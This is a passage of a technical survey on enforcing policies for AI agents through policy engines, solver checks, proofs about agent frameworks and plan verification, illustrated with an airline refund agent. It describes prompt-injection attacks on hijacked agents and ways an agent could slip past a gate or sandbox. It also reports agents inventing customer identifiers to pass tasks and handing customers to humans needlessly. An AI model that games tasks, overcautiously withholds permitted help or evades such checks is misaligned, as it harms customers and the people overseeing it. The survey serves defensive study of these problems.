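NOMOS stores facts from earlier in the conversation, but each rule checks a single call. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe an engine from Google whose policies cover whole sequences of calls. It works like Schneider's security automata, but it also stores the results of earlier calls and can compare later arguments with them. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to list the invoices first, then allows a payment only to Acme and only for a listed amount. The same approach would suit the airline's second property, that the refund amount comes from the booking record. A policy could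 require a lookup, then a cancellation, then one refund equal to the amount the lookup returned.

Sapien writes a new policy for every request because a general assistant has no fixed job. For example, sending money is right if the user asked for a refund to a friend, but wrong if the user only asked for a summary of the inbox. A language model writes the policy before the agent starts. It is given only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so an injected instruction cannot reach it. If the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list, the model leaves a gap in the policy and fills it once the agent has fetched the list. When code cannot judge a condition, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, the policy can call another model to answer a yes-or-no question.

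The evaluation of Sapien assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent. It counts an attack as ruled out only if the policy permits no sequence of calls that reaches the attacker's goal. Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, depending on the model, while a simple list of allowed tools for each task ruled out 83–87%. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks across many applications, the figures were 62–85% for Sapien and 22–35% for the list. NOMOS's zero in banking is not comparable with these figures, because Yu and colleagues counted only what an actual agent did under attack, rather than everything a hijacked agent could have done.

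More than four fifths of the attacks that remained possible depend on the meaning of text. For example, one Toolathlon attacker wants a summary of interview feedback to present a rejected candidate as a strong hire. A rule can restrict the file's name and the tool that writes it, but it cannot check whether the summary is accurate.

The added protection slightly reduced the number of completed tasks and took a lot of time. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy, and writing each policy took 43 to 100 seconds. Some policies were also wrong, such as one that required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database listed "London Luxury". Nobody reviews a policy that a model writes for a single request. An airline's rules are the same for every passenger, so the airline can write them once, have someone check them, and use only Sapien's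 memory of earlier calls.

### Translating policy into rules

If someone misreads the policy when writing a rule, the gate will repeat the error in every later decision, and the log will show that the gate worked as designed. Dantas and colleagues, who surveyed 38 studies, call translating policy into rules the bottleneck. They report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of a model's translations from English into a formal language kept the intended meaning, even though about 96% of the translations behind the 24.8% figure were well formed.

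That range comes from a single benchmark, Planetarium. Its two ends are the results for GPT-4o without special training and for the best model trained for the task. The target language, PDDL, describes planning problems, not rules about who may do what. Dantas and colleagues give the figure their lowest grade for certainty, and it does not give a usable error rate for airline rules.

Newer tests with actual policy languages still find a wide gap between valid rules and correct ones. In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) asked two frontier models to turn 375 written requirements into Cedar rules. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar for 97.9% of the requirements but fully met only 33.6% of them. Claude Opus 5 always wrote valid Cedar and fully met 30.7%. The scoring was strict because a policy had to pass every check for its requirement, though both models passed around 70% of the individual checks.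 They had one attempt each, with no feedback.

In one of their examples, a company wants its finance managers to make payments only during business hours. The invoice must also have been approved, unless the manager is working on the company's own network. An easy mistake is to write this waiver as a separate rule that permits requests from the network, because that rule would also permit payments at midnight. The airline's policy could go wrong in the same way. If a programmer writes "may cancel within 24 hours of booking" as a separate permission and puts the ban on flown segments only in the other permission, a passenger who booked last night and flew this morning can cancel.

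Rules with more conditions seem to be harder to get right. *Reparo* (2026) compares model-written policies with tests produced independently of them. The two agreed on 98–99.6% of decisions for the language OpenFGA, 82–86.5% for Cedar and 76–80% for Rego. Most of the OpenFGA decisions depended on one condition or none, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego decisions depended on six or more. The airline's cancellation rule has about six conditions.

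Sometimes the policy is ambiguous. The airline's sentence lists the cases in which a passenger can cancel, and NOMOS turns it into a rule that blocks cancellation in every other case. Yu and colleagues call this the contrapositive, but it does not follow logically, because "you can cancel if the airline has cancelled the flight" does not rule out other grounds. Their reading is very likely what the airline meant, but it is still an interpretation that someone at the airline should confirm.

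When a document does not make clear whether a list is complete, the system in *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) sends the question to a reviewer, who may be a person or a model. The reviewer also approves each condition separately, viewing it next to the sentence it came from. A verifier then checks the finished policy against the approved conditions. The policy matched the correct one in 89.0% of 200 test cases, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly.

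Another approach is to translate the rules back into English and have a model compare them with the original sentences. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that this method found 94.6% of 650 deliberately inserted errors and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the correct rules. Errors that occur naturally may be harder to detect than the inserted ones.

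An airline can also read the rules. For *LEANGUARD* (2026), a model drafted rules from the airline, retail and telecom policies of τ²-bench, and people then corrected them by hand, producing 45 rules for 43 tools. Two of the rules are knowingly stricter than the written policy. NOMOS's ten airline rules would take far less time to read than these 45. The reader should compare each rule with everything its tool can do, because the basic economy rule looks correct if one overlooks that the same tool also handles upgrades.

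## Machine-checked proofs about the rules and the agent framework

Someone who reads ten airline rules one at a time can easily miss what two of them permit together. A solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, can find such combinations if someone has written down which outcomes would be wrong. Engineers can also prove properties of the framework, the code that passes a model's tool calls to external systems. Such proofs cover every input, including untested ones, but only under assumptions that product announcements tend to leave out.

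### How a solver checks a rule

In August 2026 Google released a verifier for rules in its Common Expression Language (CEL). Engineers use this small language to decide, for instance, which programs may start on a cluster of servers. The verifier relies on a solver called Z3. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who assumes that every network request uses either a low port number or a high one, and writes this rule, in which `||` means "or":

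`request.port > 1024 || request.port <= 80`

A solver can check whether the rule holds for every request in four steps:

1. Translate the rule into a formula about an unknown whole number p: p > 1024 or p ≤ 80.
2. Negate the formula: p ≤ 1024 and p > 80.
3. Search for a value of p that makes the negated formula true.
4. If there is one, report it as a counterexample. If the solver proves that there is none, the rule holds for every p.

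Here the verifier reports port 81. Tests on ports 22, 80 and 8080 would all have passed. The solver works on the inequalities directly instead of trying the numbers one by one, so it can also cover an infinite range.

The same method can compare two versions of a rule. In another of Google's examples, a rule allows ports 80 and 443 in production, and an AI agent shortens it to `is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`. Since `&&` ("and") takes precedence over `||` ("or"), the new rule also allows port 443 outside production. The verifier searches for an input on which the two versions disagree, and finds this case.

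An engineer can also state what must never happen, by giving the verifier assumptions and an assertion that must follow from them. This would catch the earlier mistake, where a separate rule allowed cancellation within 24 hours of booking but omitted the ban on flown segments. The engineer would assume that a segment has flown and assert that the rules refuse the cancellation. The verifier could then return a counterexample, such as a booking that is ten hours old and has a flown segment, even if nobody had thought of that case. The engineer would still have to think of the assertion.

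Google says the verifier can also determine whether an attacker could make a rule fail with an error. That matters for an airline whose policy engine skips a "forbid" rule when the field for flown segments is missing.

The verifier reports "Inconclusive" if a possible violation depends on a custom function that the solver has no description of. An airline rule that calls the company's own function to decide whether insurance covers an illness could easily get this result. In return, Google promises that every reported violation is real, and that rules that pass hold with mathematical certainty across an infinite range of inputs. The second promise needs a qualification for nested data, such as lists inside lists, because the verifier searches only to a depth that the user sets, and a bounded search normally proves nothing about deeper levels.

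Solvers can give so many definite answers about these rules because the languages are small. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect checker for programs in general, but Cedar, the policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has no loops and stores nothing between requests. This also limits a Cedar rule to evaluating one request at a time.

### Cedar rules in front of an agent's tools

AWS uses Cedar in AgentCore, its platform for running agents. Amazon announced the platform's Policy feature in December 2025, giving a rule that blocks refunds over $1,000 as an example, and released the feature for general use in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

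An administrator can write the rules in Cedar or describe them in English. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that a language model turns an English description into draft rules. Ordinary software then compares the draft with the list of tools and rejects any rule that mentions a tool or argument that does not exist. Next, a solver-based program, Cedar Analysis, turns each rule into a formula and looks for signs of a mistake, and its findings guide corrections to the draft. When the administrator attaches the rules to the agent's gateway, the program analyses the whole set again, because rules that are fine separately may conflict.

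AWS gives several examples of what the analysis finds:

- One rule permits a refund if the customer's tier is Gold and also Platinum. No customer has two tiers, so the rule never permits anything. The author meant "or".
- Another permits a discount if the order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100, so it permits every order.
- A third permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, but a separate ban covers refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. Bans override permissions in Cedar, so the permission has no effect.

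It also compares old and new versions of a rule set. In one update, an exception for limited-edition products gains a second condition, that the order must exceed 200 items. This narrows the exception, so the new rules permit more orders even though the added condition looks like a restriction. For example, they permit an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old rules would have refused.

Most of these checks need no statement of what the company wants, because a rule that can never apply is almost certainly a mistake. But without such a statement, they miss mistakes that leave the rules consistent, such as typing $5,000 instead of $500. The faulty retail rule that blocked customer lookups until the customer was authenticated would probably pass too, because it permits lookups for authenticated customers and doesn't include the fact that authentication requires a lookup. AWS says that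 the analysis "significantly improves the accuracy" of the drafts, but gives no figure. The gap Zhou and colleagues found between valid and correct Cedar suggests how much work remains.

The gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the rules by refusing every call that no rule permits. It also hides from the model any tool that the rules would always refuse. The AWS engineer Marc Brooker (2026) shows a rule that lets a user named "refund-agent" issue refunds under $500, and writes that no errant prompt, context or memory can bypass it. That seems right for calls that go through the gateway, and AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes the guarantee as applying to those calls. The rule would not apply to refunds that an agent issued through some other connection to the payment system.

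It also matters where the facts in a rule come from. In AWS's discount example, the customer's tier comes from a signed login token that the model cannot alter, but the model supplies the order quantity. The amount in Brooker's refund rule also comes from the model, as an argument in its tool call. If the booking record lists $408 and the agent requests a $480 refund, the rule permits it, and would permit ten such refunds in a row.

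AWS has since added rules, written in a language called Dogwood, that take earlier calls in the session into account, as AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains. According to AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, these rules can restrict the order of calls, set prerequisites and rate limits, and limit cumulative effects. A cumulative limit would stop the ten refunds.

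### What AWS claims for Greenlight

AWS announced a broader service, Greenlight, on December 1, 2026, which is in preview. A language model drafts the rules from material the customer selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* reports that a solver then checks for conflicting rules and for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Such a path can combine several permissions that are harmless on their own. For example, an airline agent that may change the contact address on a booking and email the itinerary to that address can send passenger data to any email address.

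The customer's team can see which recorded calls a rule would have blocked before accepting it. This is similar to the replay that exposed the reversed telecom rule, and is probably the feature most likely to catch a misread policy. Approved rules go to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents, and the agent cannot change them in either place. Greenlight can later propose new rules based on what the agent did, but people must approve those too.

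AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told the launch audience that mathematical logic leaves no "chance of misinterpretation or any way an agent can break a specified rule", according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. Another AWS manager promised "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement" (quoted in Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*).

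Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services, is more careful in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, a Czech article based on an interview. He explains that if the solver finds no path that breaks a rule, the result is a proof, but only for the rules and system that the organisation has specified and modelled. The legal and finance departments may want contradictory rules, and people have to decide between them. Bice also calls Greenlight one tool among several and says there is no single solution to AI safety.

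Garman's claim about breaking a specified rule is compatible with this, provided that the gateway works and the agent can't bypass it. The claim about misinterpretation is not compatible, because a solver can show that a formula has only one reading but not that this reading is what the airline's lawyers meant by the English sentence.

No gate can enforce some of the promised rules, either. Bice's example for an airline agent is never to leave a passenger stranded. A gate could refuse to cancel a booking until the passenger has another one, which is a safety property, but it cannot find the passenger a seat. Garman's example, reported by Goldstuck in *AWS re:Invent*, is a family of four whose flight Delta Air Lines has to rebook, with all four on the same plane and their paid bags transferred. If the agent rebooks all four in a single call, a gate can refuse any call that splits them up.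 If it rebooks them one at a time and the plane fills up after the second, refusing to book the third on another flight does not put the family on one plane.

Garman also argues that an agent with 99.9% accuracy has only about a 37% chance of getting all of 1,000 independent decisions right. Rules help only with errors that break them. If half of the agent's errors are permitted actions that are wrong for the passenger, and the agent recovers from every refusal, its chance of getting all 1,000 decisions right rises to about 61%. This is a real improvement, but well short of what an airline might expect from a "proof".

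### A proof that covers every model

A proof about the rules is of little use if the software around the model doesn't apply them. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved that a small agent framework called PocketFlow applies its policy whatever the model does. They believe this is the first such proof for an agent framework.

PocketFlow represents a workflow as a graph and moves from node to node according to the action each node returns. Moon and Varshney wrote their version of it in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks proofs about the code and whose compiler can translate the result into Python. They represented the model as a method with no body that returns a value of type `Action`. Since the code doesn't specify how the method picks that value, any proof has to work for every value of the type, whether it comes from a well-behaved model, a hijacked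 one or a random number generator. In theory, a proof could also cover every possible content of Hamlen and colleagues' input tape, which holds everything unpredictable about a program.

The type has four kinds of action. Under the policy, the framework can read files only inside a chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take another step only while the run is below a fixed limit.

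In the theorem, each step of a run has four parts: the state s before it, the model's action a, an event e at the boundary with the outside world, and the state s′ after it. If the framework refuses an action, e is an event with no effect. The policy is a test Π(s, a, e, s′) that every step must pass. The proof compares an abstract description of the framework, M, with a concrete description of how it operates, I. Each has its own version of the policy. Moon and Varshney prove four things:

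1. Every step of M passes M's policy, for every possible sequence of actions.
2. M and I start in matching states.
3. From matching states, whatever step I takes, M can take one with the same action and a matching event, and the resulting states match again.
4. If M's step passes M's policy, the matching step of I passes I's policy.

It follows that, for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, every step of I passes its policy:

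Π_I(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) for all i ≥ 0

The argument is by induction. The two descriptions start in matching states, and each step preserves the match, so every run of I has a counterpart in M with the same actions. The counterpart is safe by point 1, so the run of I is safe by point 4. If the model outputs a request for a file outside the folder, only events that do not read the file pass the test.

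To apply the theorem to a deployed system, Moon and Varshney must also assume that everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the checked interface, which they call effect exclusivity. A tool that opens its own network connection breaks this assumption. Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee is almost worthless when an approved tool can run arbitrary commands, because an agent that uses only approved tools can then do nearly anything.

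Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee, unlike one based on a model's training, does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, but I find it less convincing for the deployed system, because a more capable model may be better at finding a way around the interface. They mention a Linux flaw that let a program gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. If an agent exploited such a flaw, the proof would remain valid but would no longer describe everything the agent could do. They therefore recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox.

 

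### What the proof takes on trust

Moon and Varshney list what must be right for the guarantee to hold. An airline that used such a framework could run into trouble with any of these items:

| Trusted item | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| The policy | The list of approved tools includes a refund tool that should require staff approval |
| The definitions that match states and events in the two descriptions | A refund in the concrete description matches a harmless lookup in the abstract one |
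| Effect exclusivity | A tool's code contacts the payment system directly |
| The code that turns the model's reply into an `Action` | The parser runs a command hidden in the reply before it returns an action |
| Dafny's verifier and compiler | The compiler drops a check while translating the code into Python |

The third of these is probably the hardest to maintain, because any programmer who adds a tool can break it without touching the verified code. The code in the fourth row includes the parser, a small connecting module and the component that supplies actions while the system runs.

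The list omits the model, its prompt and its training, which is the main attraction of the approach. It also omits Python, the operating system and the hardware, but only because Moon and Varshney place them outside the theorem and leave them to sandboxing and other safeguards. An airline would still depend on all three, and on the tools, because a framework can correctly pass on a permitted call to `cancel_reservation` and the tool can then cancel the wrong booking.

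Moon and Varshney tested the compiled Python with both permitted and forbidden actions, and the code recorded only permitted events. This is some evidence that the compiler preserved the checks. The test could not detect an effect that bypassed the framework, because the framework would not have recorded it.

### Proofs of nothing

A proof can succeed because the specification requires too little. For example, a workflow that never writes refunds to the log satisfies "Every refund in the log has an approval." The risk is greater when a language model writes the specification, because a model that has to produce something provable may restate what the code does. Moon and Varshney had Claude models write both the specifications and the proofs, and took two kinds of precaution.

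The model wrote the safety property without access to the code, using only a description of the interface and a template for the property. A later stage could read the code but could not weaken the property.

They also required each specification to pass three tests before the final proof attempt. First, the Dafny text had to parse and type-check within 30 seconds. Second, the verifier had to reject the proof after the pipeline removed almost all of its content, because a specification is too weak if a nearly empty proof satisfies it. Third, the verifier had to reject a version of the proof in which a language model had inserted a plausible mistake.

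They tried this on two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions, in four runs total. For comparison, they also let the model read the code while it wrote the property. Every specification passed the three tests, and Dafny accepted every final proof.

One of those proofs was vacuous. The template had no fields for the data that the document workflow handles. When the model could read the code, it detected the mismatch and left the corresponding template field empty. The safety property applied to every entry in that field, so it was true only because there were no entries. When the model could not read the code, it used a template field to stand in for the missing one, and the property was no longer vacuous. Hiding the code therefore helped here, although a single workflow is weak evidence, and someone still has to confirm that the stand-in means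 the right thing.

The three tests missed the hole because they altered a different part of the proof. Moon and Varshney propose another test that would check whether a run can put something into each field the property describes. An airline could do a rough version by hand, issuing one test refund and seeing whether it appears in the data the property covers.

### Cheaper proofs

Such proofs used to be too expensive for most companies because specialists had to write the specifications and proofs by hand. Moon and Varshney's runs each used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), and Dafny checked each path through the workflow in under three seconds. However, PocketFlow is deliberately tiny, and they have not yet tried the method on a framework with dozens of kinds of action.

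Even when a proof is easy to produce, it guarantees only the property that was proved. An airline might prove that its refund code can never crash with a memory error, but the same code could still pay every passenger twice.

If the method works on larger systems, it could be practical for an airline to verify the gateway and the refund code as well as the rules. Making proofs easier to produce helps less with deciding what to prove, which is also where the document workflow went wrong.

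### The airline's eight properties

As they stand, neither the AWS products nor the PocketFlow proof establishes the airline's properties. PocketFlow's policy checks only whether a tool is on the approved list, so it would let the agent cancel a flight that has already flown. But an airline could use the same methods to prove several of these properties.

For property 1, a solver can prove that the rules block every cancellation when the booking record shows a flown segment or has no field for flown segments. A proof about the agent framework could also show that the workflow always fetches the record before it cancels, because Moon and Varshney's policy can refer to the current state, which can include earlier lookups. The airline would still have to choose how old the record may be.

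The interface design could guarantee Property 2, that the refund amount comes from the booking record. If the refund action takes only a reservation number, and verified code looks up the amount, the model cannot specify $480. Moon and Varshney recommend narrow interfaces like this, and for refunds this seems better than any rule about which amounts to accept.

Property 3 needs both proofs. A solver can show that the rules never permit a refund unless the approval field is true. The framework proof then has to show that only a staff member's approval can set that field, since otherwise the model could set it in a tool call.

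For property 4, a proof can show that the workflow contacts only approved addresses, but not that the message to the partner hotel reveals nothing about the passenger's illness. Moon and Varshney's policy tests one step of one run, and detecting this kind of leak requires comparing two runs.

The step limit in PocketFlow partly satisfies property 5. It stops the agent from looping forever, but the proof does not model time, so a run can still wait indefinitely for a tool or a staff member to reply.

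Properties 6, 7 and 8 concern whether the passenger confirmed, whether the record is true and what the passenger wanted. In these proofs, the confirmation and the record are inputs. A solver can prove that the rules give the right answer both when the passenger confirmed and when they did not, but other software still has to determine which case applies to JK9O19.

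## Checking a workflow graph or plan before it runs

Proving that the agent framework applies its rules doesn't show that the airline's developers connected the steps correctly. Suppose a developer adds a shortcut for flights the airline has cancelled, and the shortcut skips staff approval. The framework would run it exactly as written every time. A program can find this kind of mistake by searching the workflow graph if the steps are fixed in advance. When a model plans each task afresh, the check has to happen after the model writes its plan and before it acts.

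### Six checks on a fixed graph

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that extracts the graph from workflows written in four common frameworks and converts it to a single format. In this format, the graph has one entry node and a set of exit nodes. Each node has a label for its kind, such as tool, language model, router or human, and each tool node lists the tools it can call. Edges also have labels, one of which marks a conditional branch.

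The program then checks that:

1. some path leads from the entry to each exit;
2. some path leads to an exit from every node that a run can reach;
3. every node other than an exit has an outgoing edge;
4. every edge out of a router is conditional;
5. the graph contains a human node;
6. every tool node names its tools.

The second check catches loops with no exit, like the one between "analyze" and "verify". It does not prove the airline's property 5, that the process always finishes, because a loop with an exit passes even if the router never takes that exit.

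The airline's workflow would pass the fifth check even if nobody approved refunds, because a member of staff handles passengers who have already flown, and that step counts as a human node. Agentproof therefore offers a stricter version, which tests whether every path to a chosen tool passes through a human node.

### Deleting the approval step

The stricter test is simple enough to do by hand. With the developer's shortcut, the airline's graph has these edges:

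- start → read message → fetch booking → router
- router → staff handover → end (if a segment has flown)
- router → compare with policy (if not)
- compare with policy → ask passenger → approve → cancel → refund → end
- compare with policy → cancel (if the airline cancelled the flight)

The program deletes the two human nodes, "staff handover" and "approve", along with their edges, then marks every node still reachable from the start. It marks "read message", "fetch booking", "router", "compare with policy" and "ask passenger". It also follows the shortcut to "cancel", and from there to "refund". So at least one path reaches the refund tool without a human step, and the program prints it for the developer.

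Without the shortcut, the search stops at "ask passenger" without reaching the refund tool, so any path to that tool in the full graph must use a deleted node. This proves property 3 for the graph, whatever the model writes at any step. The search is fast because it visits each node and edge at most once. Xavier and colleagues ran their structural checks on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes in about a tenth of a second.

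The proof depends on the extracted graph being correct. In LangGraph, Agentproof identifies a human node by the word "human" in its name. It would mistake a human step called "approve" for a model step and raise a false alarm. A model step called "summary_for_human" would cause a worse error, because Agentproof would accept it as a human approval.

Even with a correct graph, the test establishes only that a human step lies on every path. It does not check the person's answer, so it would pass a workflow where a developer had connected the "reject" button to the refund tool. Any human node also satisfies it, so if the graph lists the passenger's "yes" as a human step, the passenger could count as the approver. The test also cannot show whether the approver reads anything before clicking.

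### Ordering rules as automata

Suppose the workflow also handles families with several bookings, looping back after each refund to cancel the next booking. Staff approve only the first refund. The workflow still passes the deletion test, because the path to the second refund went through "approve" before the first. To find the fault, a check has to track what has happened since that approval.

Agentproof supplies this memory by turning ordering rules into automata, small machines like the ones Schneider used to describe monitors. The rule `refund -> F approve` requires an approval after each refund and before the next one. A refund moves the automaton from "idle" to "waiting", and an approval moves it back. A second refund before an approval moves it to "violated", where it stays.

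The program then searches pairs, each made up of a node in the graph and a state of the automaton. Part of the search on the family's workflow looks like this:

| Node | State of the automaton |
|---|---|
| approve | idle |
| cancel | idle |
| refund | waiting |
| next booking | waiting |
| cancel | waiting |
| refund | violated |

The search ends even if the graph has loops, because the number of pairs of node and automaton state is finite. A graph with 12 nodes and an automaton with three states give at most 36 pairs.

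By itself, this rule would allow a workflow that pays a single refund with no approval. Adding the deletion test meets the airline's requirement, because the test guarantees a human step before the first refund and the rule guarantees an approval between each refund and the next.

Agentproof's rule language cannot directly express a requirement that something happened earlier, which is easy to forget. One of Xavier and colleagues' sample policies, "Deploy approval", is `deploy -> F approve`. It puts the approval after the deployment, and a workflow that deploys once and never asks for approval would pass.

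Like any search of the graph, this one may report a path that no real run would take, but it finds every violation the graph allows.

### How many real bugs a graph reveals

Xavier and colleagues tried Agentproof on 18 workflows with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five of them (27%) had a structural defect. In one, the step that drafts replies to ordinary emails was not connected to the step that sends them, so the replies were never sent. Ten workflows (55%) failed the rule about human steps, which requires only a human node somewhere in the graph. Xavier and colleagues concede that some of the ten may not have needed one because their tasks were low-risk. They also built all 18 workflows themselves and put in typical mistakes on purpose, so the percentages do not indicate how common such defects are in practice.

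Chen and colleagues examined 861 problem reports from 13 frameworks and classified 783 as workflow bugs. Such bugs can be expensive, as when a loop of "analyze" and "verify" steps ran up a $47,000 bill in a run that should have cost less than $50.

Only about a quarter of the 783 bugs were visible in the shape of the graph. The rest depended on what the steps do. For example, two steps that run at the same time may write to the same slot of shared state, and one result silently overwrites the other. If one of the airline's steps calculated a refund while another calculated a voucher, and both stored the result as "amount", the passenger could get the wrong sum even with the approval step in the right place. In other cases, the workflow prompted a person to confirm a result before any step had produced one.

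Chen and colleagues' own analyser therefore labels each step with facts about its behaviour, such as how a slot combines simultaneous writes. On 135 buggy workflows drawn from the reports, it found 84% of the bugs, and 9% of its warnings were wrong. It also found 36 bugs that nobody had reported. Chen and colleagues excluded bugs that leave no trace in the workflow's definition from the collection, so the analyser would miss more than 16% of everything that can go wrong in a workflow.

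### The "verifier tax"

An agent that plans as it goes has no fixed graph to search. A gate can still refuse each bad call, but whether the customer gets any help depends on what the agent does next. Blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and complete in most settings, a result that Dantas and colleagues consider the most consequential in their survey.

The result comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. In the version with a safety verifier, the same model planned each step, proposed the action and then judged it against the policy. After three rejections in a row, the last proposal went through, though this happened in only 28 of nearly 2,000 runs. A run counted as safe only if it contained no violations.

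| | Complete, no verifier | Complete and safe, no verifier | Complete, verifier | Complete and safe, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Hardly any runs were safe and complete even without the verifier, so blocking did not cause the low figures. The verifier failed to turn unsafe runs into safe ones. The 94% figure is less reliable than the task outcomes, because it applies to one model on the retail desk, and Sah and colleagues describe it as a share of proposed calls in one place and a share of runs in another.

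Most of the retail violations involved made-up identifiers. When one customer was reluctant to share personal details, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345. The tool accepted this, and the run got full marks. No verifier was running, so these models probably take shortcuts like this from the start. Dantas and colleagues suggest that agents invent identifiers because the verifier has blocked the legitimate route, which would not explain this case.

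Rejections did not seem to reduce task success much. Runs with a rejection but no tool errors succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. The larger drawback was the extra computing, since versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Sah and colleagues call this overhead the "verifier tax", a term Dantas and colleagues use for the gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely.

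Other systems have enforced rules while increasing the number of tasks completed. The NOMOS gate raised the airline agent's success rate, partly because refusing was often the right outcome. Dantas and colleagues also describe Agent-C, which steers the model towards a permitted tool call as the model writes it. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. This suggests that agents do better when something points them to a permitted action. Agent-C does this one call at a time, whereas a plan that follows the rules can do it for the whole task.

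### A plan that forgets the flown-flight check

In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a plan for each request, and a verifier checks the plan before the agent calls any tool. The plan is a small program made up of states. In each state, the program performs at most one action, such as a tool call, and then moves to another state, sometimes depending on a condition. He and colleagues give this plan for the request "Cancel reservation RES123":

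1. Look up the reservation.
2. Work out how many hours ago the passenger booked.
3. Go to step 4 if the answer is 24 or less, if the ticket is business class, or if insurance covers the reason. Otherwise, refuse.
4. Cancel the reservation.

The plan has no step to check whether the passenger has already flown, although it looks reasonable. Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, the language Moon and Varshney used for their framework proof, and checks three things.

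The first is tool contracts. Each tool has a precondition, which its inputs must satisfy, and a postcondition, which its result should satisfy. A payment tool might require a positive amount and promise a confirmation number. Let Σ(s) stand for everything the plan has established by the time it reaches state s, and let g be the condition on the branch it takes. For a tool with precondition P, the verifier has to prove:

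Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P

The next check is progress, meaning the plan cannot get stuck. Every state must be reachable for some input, and wherever the plan branches, at least one condition must be true. Step 3 passes because its "otherwise" covers every remaining case.

The last is policy compliance. The airline's rule about flown flights becomes a formula about the calls in a run:

∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true

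In words, every cancellation c must come after a call c′ to the tool that checks for flown flights. Both calls must concern the same reservation, and the check must have confirmed that no segment has flown. Without running the plan, the verifier logs the calls that each path through it would make. The log for any path that ends in a cancellation has no call to the flown-flight check, so the formula is false. The verifier rejects the plan and returns the broken rule to the model, which repairs the plan and submits it again.

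A passenger may also cancel if the airline has cancelled the flight, but the plan refuses such a passenger unless another ground applies. Soteria's two cancellation rules would not catch this error, because they only define when a cancellation is forbidden, and a refusal breaks neither. The flown-flight rule also does not limit how old the check may be.

Another of Soteria's rules, similar to the airline's property 2, requires the refund amount to derive from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. An amount the model made up would fail, but twice the fare would pass because it also derives from that lookup.

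*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks model-written plans with a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach. In one example, a security team forbids cutting a computer off from the network without approval. A monitor would detect a missing approval only at the last step, after the agent had spent time and money analysing the alert. The model checker finds it in the plan and returns the offending path, so that the model can add the approval step. The checker treats every loop as able to stop or repeat after any round, which covers every possible number of rounds but also leads it to reject some safe plans. Soteria instead rejects every plan that contains a loop.

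### The monitor behind the plan

A verified plan helps only if the agent follows it, and the agent is a language model that may do something else. Verification can also fail. In the main experiments, Soteria gave the model eight retries and then went ahead with the best partly verified plan. A run-time monitor therefore checks every tool call against the same rules. Suppose that the agent has a plan without the flown-flight check:

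1. The agent looks up RES123. No rule restricts lookups, so the monitor allows the call.
2. The agent tries to cancel. The monitor adds the call to the log provisionally, finds no earlier flown-flight check and blocks it. The error message names the missing call.
3. The agent runs the check, which confirms that no segment has flown.
4. The agent tries again, and the monitor allows the cancellation.

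Throughout the task, the agent sees the remaining steps of its plan as a flowchart, so after a refusal it can look for another permitted step. The monitor also compares each tool's result with its postcondition and aborts the run if they don't match, because the proof relied on that postcondition.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks from the airline and retail desks of τ²-bench and from Toolathlon, the benchmark of longer tasks. They recorded no violations. The share of tasks completed without a violation was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than under the best of four alternatives, which included using no guardrail. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

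| | Completed, no guardrail | Completed without a violation, no guardrail | Completed without a violation, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The gain in retail was large because, without a plan, the model often collected all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human instead of making the change. This happened in 23 of the 114 tasks. On Toolathlon, Opus completed fewer tasks with Soteria, but it broke no rules in those it completed.

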